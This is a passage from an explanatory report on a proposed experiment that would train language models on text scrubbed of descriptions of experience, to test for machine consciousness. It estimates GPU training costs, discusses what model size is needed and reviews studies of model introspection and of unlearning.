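| 2. Descriptions of experience | About 0.001, if 10% of the text goes | Interpreting poetry, memoirs and religious writing | Partly measured, through the filter for talk about AI |
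| 3. Emotions and sensations | 0.013 | Tact, sympathy and predicting how people will react | Conjecture, with indirect support from unlearning |
| 4. Perceiving, thinking and wanting | 0.029 | Explaining what people do, including in law and history | Conjecture |
| 5. First-person narration | More than 0.029 | Ordinary dialogue, unless post-training supplies it | Conjecture |

The second column is an extrapolation, but it shows that the amount of text isn't the main obstacle when the original corpus is very large. With a starting corpus of 550 billion tokens, removal at level 4 would add nearly 0.1 to the loss, and a developer would probably have to repeat text. Even then, the missing kinds of text would probably matter more than the missing tokens.

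At levels 1 and 2, a developer can reasonably expect a model about as capable as the baseline, though the effect of removing literary and personal writing at level 2 is uncertain. Removing a page about how a migraine feels shouldn't affect a model's mathematical ability, but removing many such pages might make the model slower to understand a tester who describes an experience. An explanation in the prompt should help, as it did for the models trained without the targeted biology.

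Level 3 would probably produce a model that could answer questions but was strange to talk to. If a user wrote, "My neighbour's dog died on Tuesday. What should I put in a card?", a baseline model would offer condolences. A level 3 model would have read that dogs die and that people send cards, but not that anyone is sad when a dog dies, so it might suggest the neighbour's name and the date. Such answers would be evidence only of what the filter had removed, but a tester might take them as a sign that the model had no inner life.

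At level 4, the tester could no longer ask most of the proposed questions, even if the model remained good at programming. Using a larger model wouldn't solve this, because its training text would lack the same words. This loss of ability is a second reason to prefer level 2, besides the wording of the questions.

A developer could test some of these conjectures on small models before paying for a full-sized one. The developer would train models at each level on the same number of tokens, along with controls whose training data had the same amount of text removed at random from the same kinds of writing. The test questions should use only words that survive at every level. SocialIQA would need changes, since a level 3 model could fail a question about how somebody feels simply because its training text lacked the word "feels". Mia's key would be a better question. If the level 4 model predicted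 that she would go to the jar while its control predicted the drawer, removing the words would have reduced the model's understanding of people as well as its vocabulary for describing them.

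## What the training runs would cost

Renting the chips to train one eight-billion-parameter model on a scrubbed corpus would cost about $100,000 at late-2026 prices. A run as large as the one in the LessWrong plan would cost about $6 million. Both figures cover a single successful run, but the experiment needs several.

### Estimating one run

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run, $C$, follows from the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token:

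$$C\approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters that process each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. If a chip performs $s$ operations per second and rents for $p$ dollars an hour, then

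$$\text{cost}\approx\frac{6ND}{3600\,s}\times p$$

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies still rent out, can in theory perform almost $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice it is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, so a reasonable value for $s$ is $4\times10^{14}$, about 40% of the maximum. A common round figure for the rental price is two dollars an hour.

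Training a model with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens would take about 33,000 chip-hours by the formula and cost about $67,000. A cluster of 256 chips would finish in under six days.

The LessWrong plan would copy the design of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks, so only about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.1 million chip-hours, or $4.1 million. Moonshot kept the design for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) lists the same 32 billion active parameters for that model, and about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

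A similar run suggests that the formula is roughly right. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported using 2.66 million chip-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula predicts 2.28 million, about 14% too few. But DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at using chips efficiently. If a less experienced team managed only $2.5\times10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, its run would cost 60% more than the formula predicts.

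A team might also manage with less text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters that was pretrained on only about 8.2 trillion tokens but was still competitive with leading open-weight models. Its developers credit better data processing. That run would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, just over half of Kimi K2's total.

### What chips cost now

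Two dollars an hour is now too low an estimate for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 by 28 November. These sources measure prices differently, so the table shows more a range than a trend.

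| H100 price per hour | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Kimi K2's size, 15.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $57,000 | $3.5 million |
| $2.00 (round figure) | $67,000 | $4.1 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $78,000 | $4.9 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $91,000 | $5.7 million |
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $98,000 | $6.1 million |
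| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | $118,000 | $7.3 million |

Newer chips wouldn't necessarily save money. The B200, the H100's successor, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, more than three times the H100's price. According to Nvidia's specifications, it is only a little over twice as fast at the same precision, so each operation would cost more unless the team used very low-precision arithmetic that the H100 doesn't support.

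Future prices are hard to predict. The H100 price rose 2.1% in the last week of November, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The estimates below use $2.95.

### What the formula leaves out

Control models are probably the largest omitted cost. Training the scrubbed model and five controls, including the baseline, would cost about $590,000 at eight billion parameters and $37 million at Kimi K2's size. A team could train most of the controls at a smaller size, but then it would have to assume that the large model behaves like the small ones.

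Published filtering studies have used small models, for which several runs are affordable. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their biology study would cost about $47,000 to train at $2.95 an hour. Even with models of a similar size, Tice and colleagues could afford only one run per condition.

The formula also assumes that nothing goes wrong. When a chip breaks down or training becomes unstable, a team can usually go back to a saved copy and lose only hours or days. A serious leak is more expensive, because the text has already affected the parameters. If each run has a probability $q$ of containing a leak bad enough to make the team discard the model, the average number of runs needed is

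$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

If each run has a one-in-two chance of failing, the team should expect to pay for two runs on average. The chance of failure should fall after each failed run as the filter improves, but nobody has estimated it even for the first.

Post-training may use very little computation. DeepSeek reported using about 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, or 0.2% of the model's total training, though developers now often use far more for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For a scrubbed model, the main expense would be paying people to check dialogues and compare answers, because an existing chatbot doing this work might pass on the concept of consciousness.

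In a small project, salaries could exceed the cost of chips. Three engineers at an assumed $250,000 each per year would cost more in a year than all six eight-billion-parameter runs. For a model the size of Kimi K2, the same salaries would be a small part of the budget.

### The LessWrong budget

The LessWrong plan estimates that computing would cost $3 million to $30 million. A single full-size run at $6.1 million falls within that range, but the scrubbed model and its five controls would need six such runs, and $30 million would pay for fewer than five. The two people proposing the plan say they have never trained a model from end to end, and they hope for help from someone on the Talkie project.

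The budget allows about $30,000 to prepare a first dataset and $1 million for the full one. At two operations per parameter for each token, $1 million would pay for a 16-billion-parameter model to read all 15.5 trillion tokens once. Using a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $4.4 million, and using a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, which has about 400 million parameters, would cost $25,000. The budget therefore covers several small classifiers, plus people to label examples and try to sneak passages past the filter, but not a large model to review every passage. It is also generous compared with the biology filter, which used less than 1% as much computation as training one model.

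The plan starts with a pilot, ideally for less than $100,000. One eight-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens would use almost all of that, leaving too little for the dataset or a baseline model. Smaller runs would be more informative. Training a three-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would cost about $11,000, so the team could prepare the $30,000 dataset and train six such models for roughly $96,000. The pilot could show whether the filter works and whether the controls are useful, but it couldn't settle whether a large model would pass.

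Publishing the corpus, as the plan promises, may also require legal advice, because most text on the web is copyrighted. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) offers eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text as an alternative. Two seven-billion-parameter models, trained on one and two trillion tokens of it, performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets, such as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. But those Llama models date from 2023, and a tester may need something more capable.

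### How large must the model be?

The people discussing the plan disagree about whether the smallest useful model has about 30 billion, 70 billion or a trillion parameters.

The figure of a trillion comes from the plan itself. One footnote compares base models its author has used and fine-tuned. Kimi K2 almost always understood what was going on and seemed to plan hundreds of words ahead. A 32-billion-parameter model understood obvious things but missed subtle ones, and seven-billion-parameter models sometimes missed obvious things too. These are one person's impressions, and the models also differed in training data and design, so size may not explain all of the difference.

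The 70-billion figure comes from Anima Labs, though a commenter attributed it to one member, known as Antra, rather than to the group. *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) records the claim behind it, that some introspective abilities appear only in very large models. Members of the group reach these conclusions mainly by talking to models and interpreting what the models write. The interviewer, who studies human experience in a similar way, calls both approaches "impressionistic" and "vibes-based".

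The commenter who suggested 30 billion parameters thought a trillion-parameter run was unnecessarily big and expensive. They gave no measurements but suggested a sensible way to choose a size, which is to decide what the model needs to do, find an existing model that can do it, and copy that model's training.

Some experiments have measured a related ability using concept injection. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as the ocean, add it to a model's activity while it runs, and check whether the model reports anything unusual. The results matter because a model that can't report anything about its internal states probably couldn't report an experience, even if it had one.

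In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best at introspection. But the ability was highly unreliable and depended on post-training. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the result supports using a capable model but doesn't give a minimum number of parameters.

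The best support for using about 30 billion parameters comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Qwen model with 32 billion. The model gave answers denying that anyone had injected a concept, but its internal activity contained signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI models might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the answers of a scrubbed model this size could therefore underestimate it. But the helpful prompt would be awkward to use in a consciousness test, because it tells the model what to look for.

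Two personal blogs disagree about whether detection improves with model size in the Qwen family. *Introspection at scale* reports 24,600 trials on six models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. After adjusting for differences in post-training, it found that detection improved steadily from three billion parameters upwards. *Same size, different mind* found no improvement with size, but it did find a difference between two 32-billion-parameter models, one tuned for programming and one for general instructions. It attributed the difference to the tuning, based on that pair alone.

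It isn't clear that the experiments measure introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from changes to the input. The models may only have noticed that something was odd. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other explanations could account for much of the apparent introspection, though Shiller couldn't examine the strongest commercial models directly.

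None of this work establishes a threshold. The disagreement also matters less for the computing budget than you would expect from the parameter counts, because cost depends on how many parameters are active. All parameters are active in the first three models in the table.

| Model | Active parameters | Cost with 2 trillion tokens | Cost with 15.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
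| 30 billion parameters | 30 billion | $0.7 million | $5.7 million |
| 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | $1.7 million | $13.3 million |
| 1 trillion parameters, Kimi K2's design | 32 billion | $0.8 million | $6.1 million |

On the same text, the trillion-parameter model costs about as much to train as the 30-billion-parameter one and less than half as much as the 70-billion-parameter one. In practice it would be harder to train, because its parameters have to be spread over many chips, which then spend more time exchanging data. It also needs a lot of text to make good use of its parameters, so training it on only two trillion tokens would probably be a poor choice.

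Before choosing a size, a team could use existing models to try a suggestion from the commenter who raised the 30-billion figure. The team could invent an unfamiliar concept, explain it in the prompt, and see which models can discuss it sensibly, apply it to new cases and object to a bad example. This check would cost very little. It would measure conversational ability, not introspection, but a model that failed it would be too weak for most versions of the test.

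### The project that has already begun

The person already training filtered models began the work in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. By the formula, training on a trillion tokens would cost about $37,000 for each of their three-billion-parameter models and about $98,000 for each of the eight-billion-parameter models they plan.

Their filtered corpus is based on FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu. Spending about a month on the filters made financial sense because a final run would be expensive to repeat. They also intend to release every dataset and model checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Other researchers could then repeat the questioning on the checkpoints and see when in training any unusual answers first appeared.

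When they described the project on LessWrong, they hoped to publish preliminary results in about two weeks and full results in one or two months. No results appeared to be public in early December 2026.

If an eight-billion-parameter model produced nothing interesting about experience, that would be weak evidence about larger models by the standards of every side in the dispute over size. A surprising answer would be more informative if the filters had removed what they were meant to remove. The researcher expects a successful run to help mainly by showing that the training works, which could attract funding for a larger run.

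### Could unlearning replace a new run?

Removing the concept from an existing model by unlearning would be much cheaper. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich reported that about one chip-hour of extra training made a Llama 2 model stop recalling the Harry Potter books. Pretraining that model had taken 184,000 chip-hours.

Unlearning can stop a model from giving information without removing that information from the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used unlearning to try to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. If the other facts had been removed, this shouldn't have helped the models recall them, because they couldn't be worked out from the retaught ones. But the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts.

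Filtering the pretraining text works better by this standard. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the biology that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when the researchers tried to suppress their knowledge after pretraining.

A commenter on the LessWrong plan thought that unlearning worked for facts but not for concepts. Deeb and Roger's result shows that it works less well for facts than the commenter thought, but there is some evidence that it fails for concepts. Yihuai Hong and colleagues (2024) found parameters in two language models that encoded particular subjects, such as Harry Potter, and then applied several unlearning methods. The methods barely changed those parameters and mostly just stopped the models from using them. When the researchers damaged the parameters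 directly, the models lost the associated knowledge.

Consciousness would probably be harder to remove than Harry Potter, which is closer to a collection of facts about one set of books. A model may represent the idea of experience through many of the same parameters it uses for "feel", "see" and "seem", words the tester needs to ask questions. Removing the concept may require damaging those parameters, which could make the model unable to understand the questions.

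Even an apparently successful result would be hard to interpret. The model might avoid talking about experience only because it was trained not to, as with Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method. If it did talk about experience, it might be repeating what it learned from its original, unfiltered corpus.

A newer method removes knowledge more thoroughly but saves much less computing. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to small models, then trained partly randomised copies to imitate them. In tests on language and arithmetic, the copies were as resistant to relearning as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. In a consciousness test, however, the copy would imitate a model that had once learned the concept from people, and would start with some of that model's parameters.

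Unlearning is better suited to pilot tests. A team could suppress explicit consciousness talk in an existing model for a few hundred dollars and test its planned questions on that model. If the answers showed that "Could the apples still look different to the two of them?" was unclear, the team could reword the question before paying for a new training run.
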